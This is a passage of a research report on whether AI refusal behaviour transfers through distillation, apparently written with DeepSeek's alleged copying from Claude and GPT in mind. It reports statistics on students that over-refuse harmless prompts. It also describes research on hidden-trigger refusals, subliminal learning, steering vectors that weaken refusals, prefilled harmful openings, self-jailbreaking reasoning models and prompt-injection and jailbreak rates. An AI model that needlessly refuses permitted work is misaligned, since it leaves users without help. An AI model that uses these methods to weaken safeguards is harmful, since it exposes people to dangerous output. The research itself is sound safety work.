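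| Student | HarmBench | StrongReject | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled 1.5B | 67.3 → 62.8 | 82.1 → 77.0 | 0.0 → 1.2 |
| R1 distilled 7B | 57.0 → 53.0 | 63.6 → 47.9 | 1.2 → 2.4 |
| R1 distilled 8B | 52.3 → 21.3 | 54.0 → 3.5 | 0.4 → 12.0 |

A thousand good examples made the 8B model far safer but had little effect on the 1.5B model. Size may not be the only reason, since DeepSeek built the 8B model on Llama and the two smaller ones on Qwen. The 8B model also began to refuse one harmless prompt in eight, a sign that it had not fully learned when to refuse.

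The reasoning in the training examples also mattered. When Lee, Park and colleagues removed it from the refusals that the R1 distilled models had written for themselves, the 8B model's safety score, where lower is safer, rose from 19.1 to 33.7. The 7B model's rose from 29.5 to 44.4, about where it had been before any safety training. Anthropic and OpenAI hide most of their models' reasoning, so a company that collected only Claude's final refusals might find them of limited use in teaching a reasoning model such as DeepSeek's R1 to refuse.

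That result has exceptions. The smallest Qwen3 model became slightly safer without the reasoning. Another method, DirectRefusal, attaches the same line of reasoning to every refusal. It cut the 8B model's harmful answers on StrongReject from 54.0% to 0.6%, but the model then refused half of all harmless prompts. Refusals with little or no reasoning can evidently teach a student to refuse, but the student often refuses harmless prompts too.

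A teacher's examples can also make a student less safe. Lee, Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on SafeChain, a set of safety examples written by R1, and its rate of harmful answers on StrongReject rose from 4.5% to 39.0%.

### Refusals that never appear in the student's data

In the experiments so far, the students' training data included the teacher's refusals. The reasoning and coding requests that DeepSeek allegedly sent to Claude would have drawn few refusals, so it also matters whether a student can learn to refuse from a teacher's ordinary answers.

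Mansurov and colleagues studied an artificial version of this problem. They trained a teacher to refuse whenever a prompt contained a hidden trigger and to answer normally otherwise. They then trained students on the teacher's responses to 3,000 everyday questions that did not contain the full trigger. The table shows how often each model refused prompts containing the full trigger.

| Model | Teacher | Student before training | Student trained on text | Student trained on token probabilities |
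|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4B | 100.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |

The student learned to refuse mostly from the teacher's output probabilities and hardly at all from the text of its answers. Even when the teacher answers normally, the probabilities show how likely it was to apologise instead, which can reveal a rule it never applied in the data.

These figures are for the most successful of four triggers, a combination of common words such as "name" and "many" that also appeared separately in the students' data. Averaged over all four triggers and two kinds of data, students refused 20.5% of the time after training on probabilities and 1.7% after training on text, slightly less than the 2.2% before training. Most of the results come from a single training run, but the gap between the two methods appeared in both model families.

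A normal refusal also depends on a condition, that the request is harmful. If DeepSeek asked Claude only about mathematics and code, the answers would probably reveal as little about how Claude treats weapons requests as the everyday answers revealed about the trigger. The comparison is imperfect because a random trigger means nothing to a student, but a student trained on web text already has some idea of which requests are harmful. A few refusals in the teacher's answers might therefore teach it a broad rule about harm. Mansurov and colleagues did not test this.

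The experiment also shows that searches for copied wording can miss refusals a student learned from its teacher, at least when the student learns from probabilities. The teacher always refused with the same sentence. The students that had learned to refuse apologised in other words and never reproduced that sentence exactly, even when they refused 85.5% of the time.

### Subliminal learning

A student can sometimes acquire a trait from text that has no visible connection to it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely required teacher and student to come from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports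 that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

A simplified calculation shows why a common starting point helps. Suppose teacher and student both begin with weights $\theta_0$, and training then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$, which makes it love owls. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's output on some unrelated prompt changes when its weights change slightly. On that prompt, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

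$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \Delta^{\top}\delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The last expression cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's shift and normally moves some way along it, even when the prompt is about numbers. The calculation assumes that both models have the same $J$. A student with different weights has a different $J$, so the shift that represents "owls" in the teacher may not represent anything in that student.

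Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, reached a similar conclusion by studying the models' internals. They found that the teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state, and that the student learns a similar vector. Different models represent the same idea with different vectors. When they applied vectors from OLMo, an open model family, the model became worse at predicting number sequences written by Qwen.

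#### How much of a weakened refusal passes

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, applied the idea to refusals. They used steering vectors to weaken a teacher's refusals by varying amounts, collected its answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a copy of the original model on them. They measured the share of the teacher's change that reached the student. With $A$ for the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests, this is

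$$\tau = \frac{A_{\text{student, weakened teacher}} - A_{\text{student, normal teacher}}}{A_{\text{weakened teacher}} - A_{\text{normal teacher}}}.$$

For Qwen2.5, the strongest steering raised the teacher's rate of complying with harmful requests from 4% to 92%, an increase of 88 percentage points. A student of the normal teacher complied with 6% of the requests and a student of the steered teacher with 60%, a difference of 54 points, so $\tau$ is 54/88, or about 0.61. With weaker steering $\tau$ was lower, at about 0.32 when the teacher's rate was 23%.

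The Llama 2 student's rate stayed low for longer. It was only 5% when the teacher's rate reached 45%, and rose to 25% when the teacher's reached 94%. The highest transfer ratio was 0.32. The researchers suggest that Llama 2's original safety training was harder to displace, although some of the strongly steered teacher's output was also incoherent.

The experiment shows that a loss of refusals can spread through harmless-looking answers, but not that a strong habit of refusing would spread the same way. Some of the effect may have come from a visible difference in tone, since a teacher with weakened refusals might hedge less even on harmless subjects. The most important limitation is that the teacher and student were the same model, whereas Claude and V3 are different models.

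#### Transfer between model families

Newer experiments have found that a trait can pass between models with different starting points, though it passes much more strongly when they share one. In one experiment, described in the 2026 paper *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a Qwen model was told to love cats and wrote one million number sequences. After training on them, another copy of Qwen named cats as its favourite in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama model trained on the same sequences did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

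Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made the most systematic comparison in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained many small students and counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the typical increase in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture and training data, it happened in 14% of runs, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. Transfer can therefore occur without a common starting point, but it is rarer and much weaker.

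Traits seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which animal preferences passed between unrelated models through filtered text. Sentences can contain hints that a filter misses and that any model can learn from. But a preference for an animal is much simpler than a policy on dangerous requests, so these results are weak evidence of how well refusals would transfer.

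One test reversed the roles, with a DeepSeek model as teacher and an OpenAI model as student. According to the software vendor Penligent, the company CTGT used DeepSeek's V4-Flash in July 2026 to improve the financial reasoning of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The student improved at finance but showed no statistically significant shift towards V4-Flash's selective answers on sensitive subjects. The result fits the other experiments, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a vendor's summary of another company's test.

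### The effect of harmless answers alone

A student trained only on harmless answers can refuse less than it did before. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more useful but weakened refusals they already had. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) found that a Llama 3 model trained on another model's harmless medical answers gave unsafe responses to 86% of harmful prompts, compared with 46% before training and 66% for its teacher.

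These findings give some support to Anthropic's claim about lost safeguards. They apply less clearly to V3's base model, which had few trained refusals to lose, than to a later update of a DeepSeek chat model. In either case, the developer can afterwards train the model to refuse, using its own data or someone else's.

### How many refusals 150,000 exchanges would contain

The 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's first count and the roughly 100,000 prompts behind R1's safety reward model are sets of similar size, but they could contain very different numbers of refusals. Let $N$ be the number of answers collected, $h$ the share of prompts that are harmful, $r$ the rate at which the teacher refuses those, $f$ the rate at which it refuses harmless ones, and $d$ the share of refusals that the developer deletes. The number that remains is

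$$R = N\,[\,h r + (1-h) f\,]\,(1-d).$$

No public source gives these rates for DeepSeek's exchanges, so the following values are assumptions:

- Half of the 150,000 exchanges are reasoning tasks and half are grading tasks.
- 0.5% of the reasoning prompts are harmful, compared with 50% in a dedicated safety set of 100,000 prompts.
- The teacher refuses 80% of harmful prompts and 0.2% of harmless ones, and completes every grading task.
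- A routine filter for failed answers deletes 96% of the refusals.

| Data | Answers | Refusals collected | Refusals left after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning exchanges | 75,000 | About 450 | About 18 |
| Grading exchanges | 75,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Dedicated safety set | 100,000 | About 40,100 | About 1,600 |

Under these assumptions, the safety set contains about 90 times as many refusals as the reasoning exchanges. A developer building a safety set would have no reason to delete the refusals. Even if it ran the filter on that set by mistake, more refusals would remain than the reasoning exchanges originally contained.

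Four hundred and fifty refusals might still have some effect, since 1,000 examples were enough to change the 8B R1 distilled model, but that model trained on a set devoted to safety. In a fine-tuning set of 800,000 examples, the size DeepSeek used for R1, about one example in 1,800 would be one of these refusals, or about one in 44,000 after the filter. The student would then learn almost entirely from harmless answers, which can weaken existing refusals.

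The estimate depends most on the share of harmful prompts. If that share were 1.4% instead of 0.5%, the reasoning exchanges would yield about 1,000 refusals, as many as there are examples in STAR-1. At 5%, they would yield about 3,100. The number of exchanges also matters. Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in July 2026. If these were all ordinary answers, with the same rates as the reasoning exchanges, they would include about 72,000 refusals, or 2,900 after the filter. A large enough collection could therefore accidentally contain as many refusals as a dedicated safety set has examples, if the developer did not clean it.

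#### What grades could add

Counting grading exchanges as zero leaves out the influence of the grades. If 0.5% of the 75,000 graded answers concerned harmful requests, Claude would have made about 375 safety judgements, far fewer than R1's 106,000 labelled safety prompts. A rubric written for safety would produce many more.

Grades given to answers on other subjects might also influence a student. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers used a small OLMo model to select 25,000 pairs of better and worse answers from 740,000. They chose the pairs for which an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, most increased the model's preference for the better answer. Students trained on these pairs became more sycophantic, including students built on different models. Earlier work had found that such pairs look unrelated to the trait.

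This is one of the few hidden effects that transfer easily between models. But the researchers used the teacher's internal scores and chose the pairs to produce the trait. Ordinary grades from Claude, which a customer receives as text, would probably have a much smaller hidden effect.

### Predictions for a GPT or Claude teacher and a DeepSeek student

DeepSeek's models did not share a starting point with GPT or Claude models, and DeepSeek lacked those models' full token probabilities. It therefore had little access to the two strongest routes by which refusal behaviour can transfer without visible refusals. Western models' answers about mathematics and code would probably have taught V3 or R1 very little of their teacher's refusal behaviour. If DeepSeek's models did copy refusals, they most likely learned them from text in which the teacher visibly refused.

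V3 could quite plausibly have learned to refuse from another model's simple refusals. Llama and Qwen both became safer when trained on o1-mini's, and V3's base model had fewer established behaviours that could interfere. A few thousand well-chosen examples might have been enough, far fewer than DeepSeek would have needed to copy a broad skill.

Hidden transfer becomes possible again when DeepSeek trains one of its own models on another, as it did when it merged its specialist models into V4. Any refusals that a specialist had learned from Claude could then have reached V4 even through prompts that the specialist did not refuse, and weakened refusals could have spread in the same way. However, a student may not copy all of its teacher's refusal behaviour. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but students that learned from it by on-policy distillation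 became safer without adopting this over-refusal. A specialist might therefore have influenced V4 even if the two models refused at very different rates.

The table sets out the conditions that favour each result, with a DeepSeek case to which each would apply.

| Expected result | Conditions | Possible case at DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals pass | The data pair many harmful prompts with plain refusals, and the student has little earlier safety training; or the student learns from the full probabilities of a closely related teacher | V3's base model, fine-tuned on a safety set written by GPT or Claude; V4, trained on DeepSeek's own specialists |
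| Refusals pass partly | The data contain few refusals, omit the reasoning behind them or mix them with borderline answers; or the teacher only grades the student's answers | R1 or a later model, trained on uncleaned Claude exchanges or on Claude's safety grades |
| Refusals do not pass | The data contain no refusals, and the teacher is an unrelated model that supplies only text | Any DeepSeek model trained on filtered Western answers about mathematics and code |
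| Existing refusals weaken | The student can already refuse, and the new data consist of harmless or borderline answers | An update to a finished DeepSeek chat model, with no new safety training |

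## Experiments on how copied refusals weaken

If DeepSeek copied refusals from a Western model, the training that followed could have weakened or replaced them. Researchers study this by teaching a model to refuse, training it further on something else, and counting how often it still refuses. They have found that models often lose refusals easily, and refusals learned without copying another model can be just as fragile as copied ones.

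### Refusals that depend on their opening words

Whether a model refuses can depend largely on how its answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave harmful requests to base models and supplied the first words of some answers. Llama 2's base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully when it wrote the whole answer itself, but only 2.1% when the answer began "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually follows such an apology.

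A developer can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its first words. Qi and colleagues found that existing safety training had roughly this effect, which they called shallow safety alignment. On harmful answers, the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma differed from their base versions mainly in the first few tokens. Llama 2's chat model began its replies to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". But when the researchers started its reply with the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully about half the time.

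Imitation tends to produce this pattern even if the student trains on complete refusals. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why. At each position, training on a stored reply changes the student's score for token $a$ (the number that softmax turns into a probability) in proportion to

$$\mathbb{1}[a = y_t] - \pi_\theta(a \mid c_t).$$

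The first term is 1 for the teacher's token and 0 for every other token. If the student gives the opening "I'm" a probability of 0.20, the correction is 0.80. After "I'm sorry, but I", it may already give "can't" a probability of 0.95, so the correction is only 0.05. The opening therefore receives most of the training, and the later words, in which a teacher might explain its refusal, receive little. The effect is weaker in practice than in this example. When Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models, the probability of later tokens levelled off at around 0.5, so the student still learns something from later words.

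### An apology without the judgement

A student model can learn to apologise before it learns to withhold the requested information. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, recorded one student's answers at several points in its training. After 250 steps, when asked for tools that collect email addresses, the student apologised and then offered information about popular ones. By step 500 it refused without recommending any.

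A student model that refuses consistently may still be reacting to how a request sounds. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that repeatedly training a model on refusals makes it refuse other requests that resemble the training examples. After such training, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts but also rejected over 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic.

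Unfamiliar wording can also lead a model to refuse harmless prompts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a 7B R1 distilled model after two kinds of safety training, one using the STAR-1 examples. Both versions refused every request with an explicit harmful purpose, but were less reliable when they had to infer the purpose from fragments scattered through a long text. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 36.4% with STAR-1 and 41.2% with the other method. Lee, Park and colleagues found a rate of only 2.4% for the same model and dataset, so the size of this side effect depends heavily on how researchers train and test the model.

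The evidence from other languages is mixed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their student models copied the form of o1-mini's refusals without learning the principles behind them. Yet their Llama student became slightly safer in Swahili and Javanese, which were missing from its training prompts. Memorised phrases do not easily explain this improvement, although a model can answer a Swahili question with an English apology.

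The best evidence that a student model had learned more than an opening phrase would come from one trained only on another model's final answers. It would have to refuse harmful requests in new wording and new languages, answer harmless requests that sound alarming, and stop if its own answer became harmful. None of these experiments ran all of those tests on a single student.

The student may also have already been able to recognise harmful content. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that safety-trained models retain an internal assessment of harm that researchers can detect deep into an answer. If V3's base model already had similar judgement, copied apologies might have been enough to make the model act on it.

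#### Training that goes deeper

Developers can make refusals depend less on how a response begins. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2's chat model on 256 artificial examples, many of which began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. In tests that started the model's response with 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions fell from 42–57% to 3–5%.

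Newer methods also affect more than the opening of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model learns to assess a request before deciding whether to answer. The training affects the whole assessment, most strongly near the decision. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), models learn to check answers against written safety rules instead of imitating safe answers.

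A collection of Claude's ordinary refusals would contain few examples that start as a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. Qi and colleagues note that neither people nor models would naturally write such text. If a DeepSeek model reliably switched to refusing after a harmful opening, this would suggest that its safety training went beyond copying refusals.

### How well distilled safety lasts

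Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a shallow refusal. Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on conversation summaries, 15.4% after database queries, and only 3.3% after school mathematics. Gemma's rate stayed below 3% in all three cases. When the researchers limited how much training could change the probabilities of a response's first five tokens, Llama 2's rate ended at 3.2% or lower on all three tasks, so most of the weakening had evidently occurred in the opening words.

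In October 2026, Shang and colleagues compared how well safety lasts when models learn it in different ways. One of their teachers was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had rewritten risky web pages as careful discussions, refusals and educational articles before training the base model on them. The students began as SmolLM2, SafeLM's counterpart trained without the rewritten pages. The researchers taught them to refuse and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The table shows average attack success rates on four tests.

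| How the model learned to refuse | Before mathematics | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety examples, no teacher | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Answers written by SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| On-policy distillation from a teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% |
| On-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| SafeLM itself, after ordinary safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% |

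The student that learned from SafeLM's written answers was almost perfectly safe at first but ended slightly less safe than the student without a teacher. It also had access to SafeLM's token probabilities and trained on the ordinary safety examples, so the experiment tested more than copying text. A company that copied Claude's refusals would have had less to learn from, and there is little reason to expect its model's refusals to last longer.

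The students trained on ordinary examples and those trained on SafeLM's answers ended only 1.3 percentage points apart, so a DeepSeek model losing its refusals easily is not evidence that DeepSeek copied them.

On-policy distillation from SafeLM worked much better because SafeLM could correct the student's harmful continuations, which SafeLM would rarely have written. The teacher mattered as much as the method, since on-policy distillation from a teacher with ordinary safety training gave no lasting benefit.

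The advantage was smaller when the student came from another model family. SafeLM and Llama divide text into tokens differently, so Shang and colleagues first had to match groups of tokens that covered the same words. After the mathematics training, the 3-billion-parameter Llama student had an attack success rate of 11.57% with on-policy distillation and 18.74% with ordinary safety training. For the 8-billion-parameter student, the rates were 11.86% and 16.66%. These are reductions of 38% and 29%, compared with 64% in SmolLM2. When the researchers paired tokens by position alone, the smaller Llama student's rate was 23.58%, worse than with no teacher.

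DeepSeek could not have used this method with Claude or GPT, since it lacked their full token probabilities.

#### SafeSteer

On-policy distillation can also avoid passing on a teacher's flaws. In *SafeSteer* (June 2026), the teacher is a copy of the student with a steering vector for refusal added to its internal state, which makes it refuse almost everything. The student writes responses to only 100 harmful requests. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for just 50 tokens closely associated with refusing.

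The average attack success rate fell from 4.59% to 1.48% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 2.87% to 0.91% in Qwen3 4B. The two Llama models improved much less. On 805 harmless instructions, the teachers refused at least 95% of the time, while the students refused between 1.2% and 4.0% of the time. The students' original refusal rates were between 1.4% and 2.2%, so they avoided nearly all of the teachers' excess refusals, although the rates for the two Qwen models almost doubled.

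When the researchers examined only the first token of the teacher's refusals, they found words such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". When they examined seven tokens, they also found "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful".

This result applies better to DeepSeek's distillation between its own models than to copying from Claude, because *SafeSteer* needs a teacher built from the student itself. The researchers did not test whether the students stayed safe after further fine-tuning.

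### Reasoning training and earlier refusals

In a reasoning model such as R1, a copied apology may come only after hundreds of tokens of reasoning. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that reasoning models often reason their way out of refusing. Asked how to steal customers' credit card details, for example, a model may reason that the user is a security professional testing a shop's defences. The chat models that Yong and Bach started from had attack success rates below 5%, which rose to between 60% and 95% after harmless training in mathematics, science or code. They applied the same strict standard before and after training, counting any answer rated 2 or more on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5 as a successful attack, so the standard does not explain the increase.

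Other researchers have found smaller losses, and the training method seems to matter. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct solutions. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models fulfilled, though the two studies used different requests and judges.

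| Source | Starting model | Later training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | Fine-tuning on reasoning | 10.0% | 20.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuning on reasoning | 13.3% | 25.3% |
| Cho and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | Fine-tuning on reasoning (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| Cho and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | Fine-tuning on reasoning (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
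| Cho and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Cho and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Cho and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) likewise reports that simple distillation for reasoning systematically reduces safety. However, Zhu and colleagues found that their result did not hold in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model or in two models from other families.

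Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning leaves safety essentially unchanged. Across all their tests, fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3. The reinforcement learning average includes models that began with very high rates and improved, which hides the increase in the 32B model.

Their theory gives a condition under which safety should not change. Let $g$ be the chance that a given way of answering solves the problem, $s$ the chance that it is safe, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, average safety changes by

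$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/\beta}.$$

If safe and unsafe ways of answering are equally likely to succeed, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. But the formula treats each request separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all requests, so training on mathematics can still affect how it answers a question about fraud.

Yong and Bach found high attack success rates even in models that had received only reinforcement learning, which conflicts with Cho and colleagues' conclusion. The amount of training may partly explain the difference, because Cho and colleagues stopped their runs early.

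#### Suppressed refusals

Reasoning training often seems to suppress refusals without removing a model's ability to recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked their reasoning models to classify the harmful requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. In Zhu and colleagues' two weakened models, a simple classifier could still use the internal states to identify harmful requests with 98% accuracy, but it could no longer predict whether the model would refuse.

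Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found that in several poorly aligned reasoning models, an internal refusal signal stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply just before the answer. Disabling 3% of the attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, brought attack success rates below 10%. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports a similar recovery in a model built on Qwen2.5 7B. The model gave harmful answers to more than 40% of the requests in one test, and reactivating its earlier safety behaviour brought that rate close to zero.

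A little safety data can prevent much of the loss. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to about 1,000 reasoning examples, and the resulting model refused more than 95% of harmful requests. Reinforcement learning that rewards safety can also help. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that it improved reasoning models' safety across many kinds of risk, while the effect of fine-tuning on safety examples depended on the dataset.

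### DeepSeek's order of training

Because R1 was trained from V3's base model, any copied refusals would most likely have entered it midway through training, in the examples that DeepSeek reused from V3.

| Stage of R1's training | Probable effect on copied refusals |
|---|---|
| First fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both on reasoning | Little to weaken, except refusals learned from the web |
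| Second fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples | Adds the refusals, but dilutes them with three reasoning examples for every other example |
| Second reinforcement learning, first 1,300 steps | Little change or some loss, as there is not yet a reward for safety |
| Second reinforcement learning, last 400 steps | Strengthens refusals that DeepSeek's safety reward model scores highly |

The second fine-tuning carries the greatest risk of dilution. Yong and Bach's 50 safety examples made up about a twentieth of their training set, and the same share of R1's set would be 40,000 examples. DeepSeek may have needed far fewer, since nobody has established whether the share or the number matters more. R1 was less safe than V3 in DeepSeek's own tests, which is consistent with dilution, but DeepSeek did not publish scores from before and after each stage.

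The safety reward in the last 400 steps could rebuild a weakened refusal, but not necessarily in its original form. Wording copied from GPT or Claude would persist only if it scored as well as the alternatives, so a refusal that came from a Western model might no longer resemble that model's refusals.

Merging DeepSeek's specialist models into V4 would probably not have made copied refusals more durable. In Shang and colleagues' experiment, on-policy distillation gave lasting safety only when the teacher had learned about safety from the start of its training, and DeepSeek has published nothing to suggest that its specialists did.

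Later updates could have removed or weakened copied refusals. When DeepSeek redid V4-Flash's training after the base stage in July 2026, refusals from the earlier version would have carried over only if the company reused the relevant data or models. The October upgrade of V4.1-Flash allegedly drew on GPT-6 Astra. If DeepSeek made that upgrade by fine-tuning the finished September model on Astra's answers about mathematics and code, without adding safety examples, the fine-tuning could have weakened refusals copied from another Western model.

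## DeepSeek's own distilled models as a test case

DeepSeek's best-documented distillation did not use a Western model as its teacher. When the company released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, which it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples made largely with its own models. DeepSeek named the starting model for each, and anyone can download R1, the six distilled models and their starting models. Researchers can therefore compare refusals before and after distillation without guessing which model was the teacher.

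DeepSeek trained each student for two or three passes over the examples. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company expected reinforcement learning to improve the students substantially but left it out because it wanted to demonstrate distillation. The students were therefore never trained with R1's safety reward, and they learned any refusals from their starting models or from the fine-tuning examples.

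### Six students and their starting points

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2025) tested all six students and R1 on 310 harmful requests from StrongReject and 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. A safety classifier that had agreed with human labels 88% of the time assessed the written reasoning and final answer together. The table shows the share of responses classified as safe.

| Model | Starting model | Type of starting model | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
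|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics base model | 19.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 7B student | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics base model | 36.4% | 49.6% |
| Llama 8B student | Llama-3.1-8B | General base model | 46.6% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 14B student | Qwen2.5-14B | General base model | 42.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen 32B student | Qwen2.5-32B | General base model | 50.5% | 57.2% |
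| Llama 70B student | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Assistant with safety training | 55.3% | 67.2% |
| R1 | V3 base model | General base model | 84.7% | 62.8% |

Only the Llama 70B student began as an assistant that its developer had trained to refuse. If it refuses less than its starting model, distillation weakened its existing tendency to refuse. The other five began as base models with few trained refusals, so a low score for them mainly means that DeepSeek's examples taught them little about refusing.

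R1 was much safer than any student on plain harmful requests, although DeepSeek had fine-tuned them all on the same set of examples. R1 is nearly ten times the size of the largest student, which may explain part of the gap, since larger students were mostly safer than smaller ones. The rest may come from R1's final reinforcement learning. R1 had no such advantage on jailbreaks.

The students also refused inconsistently. When Jiang and colleagues gave each model 60 of the StrongReject requests five times, the Llama 70B student responded safely 60.0% of the time, but it was safe all five times for only 33.3% of the requests. For R1, the figures were 93.7% and 78.3%. A tester who tries a request only once may therefore record a refusal that the student would not repeat on the next attempt.

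The students' reasoning seems to have overridden some of their caution. Jiang and colleagues tested several ways to change how long the models reasoned and found that responses were safest when the models skipped reasoning altogether. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, because a model that writes no reasoning has none for the classifier to mark as unsafe.

### The teacher behind the examples

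The finished R1 may have generated few of the 800,000 examples, although DeepSeek describes them as R1's output. Most came from an intermediate version that predates the safety reward, and any refusals most likely came from the examples that DeepSeek reused from V3. V3's data therefore matters more to the distilled models' safety than R1's behaviour does.

R1 would not have been a strong teacher of refusals in any case. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 responded harmfully to a substantial share of unsafe prompts, and calls this unsurprising in a model without extensive safety training.

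### The Llama 70B model before and after distillation

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. They gave the same tests to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and to the distilled model that DeepSeek built from it, with GPT-4o as the main judge.

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to requests that break laws or company policies (AirBench) | 52.9% | 46.0% | Less safe |
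| Safe responses to requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | Less safe |
| Safe responses to attempts to misuse a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | Less safe |
| Conversations in which the model never attempted phishing | 4.0% | 0.0% | Less safe |
| Successful prompt injections (planted instructions that override the user's) | 25.1% | 39.0% | Less safe |
| Successful jailbreaks | 82.1% | 74.6% | Safer |

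Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation reduced safety in all their tests, but the last row of the table contradicts this. Jailbreaks succeeded about 61 fewer times in 810 attempts after distillation, which is unlikely to be chance. The fall in safety on cyberattacks is about 18 requests out of 377 and could be chance. The drop on AirBench is more reliable because that test has 5,694 prompts. The fall of 27 points on the code interpreter test is the largest in the table.

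The changes also varied by subject. Within AirBench, the student did more than 20 points worse than its starting model on requests about security risks and operational misuse, but 11 points better on hate and toxicity. DeepSeek's examples probably added some caution while weakening Meta's safety training, since weakening alone would be unlikely to improve results on any subject.

One of the student's mistaken refusals suggests the same thing. When asked about Harry Potter's criminal history, the student answered that it had no access to "internal company information". The reply doesn't fit the question and looks like a phrase learned from examples about something else. The student refused harmless prompts slightly more often than its starting model did, fully answering 94.8% of them compared with 96.8% before.

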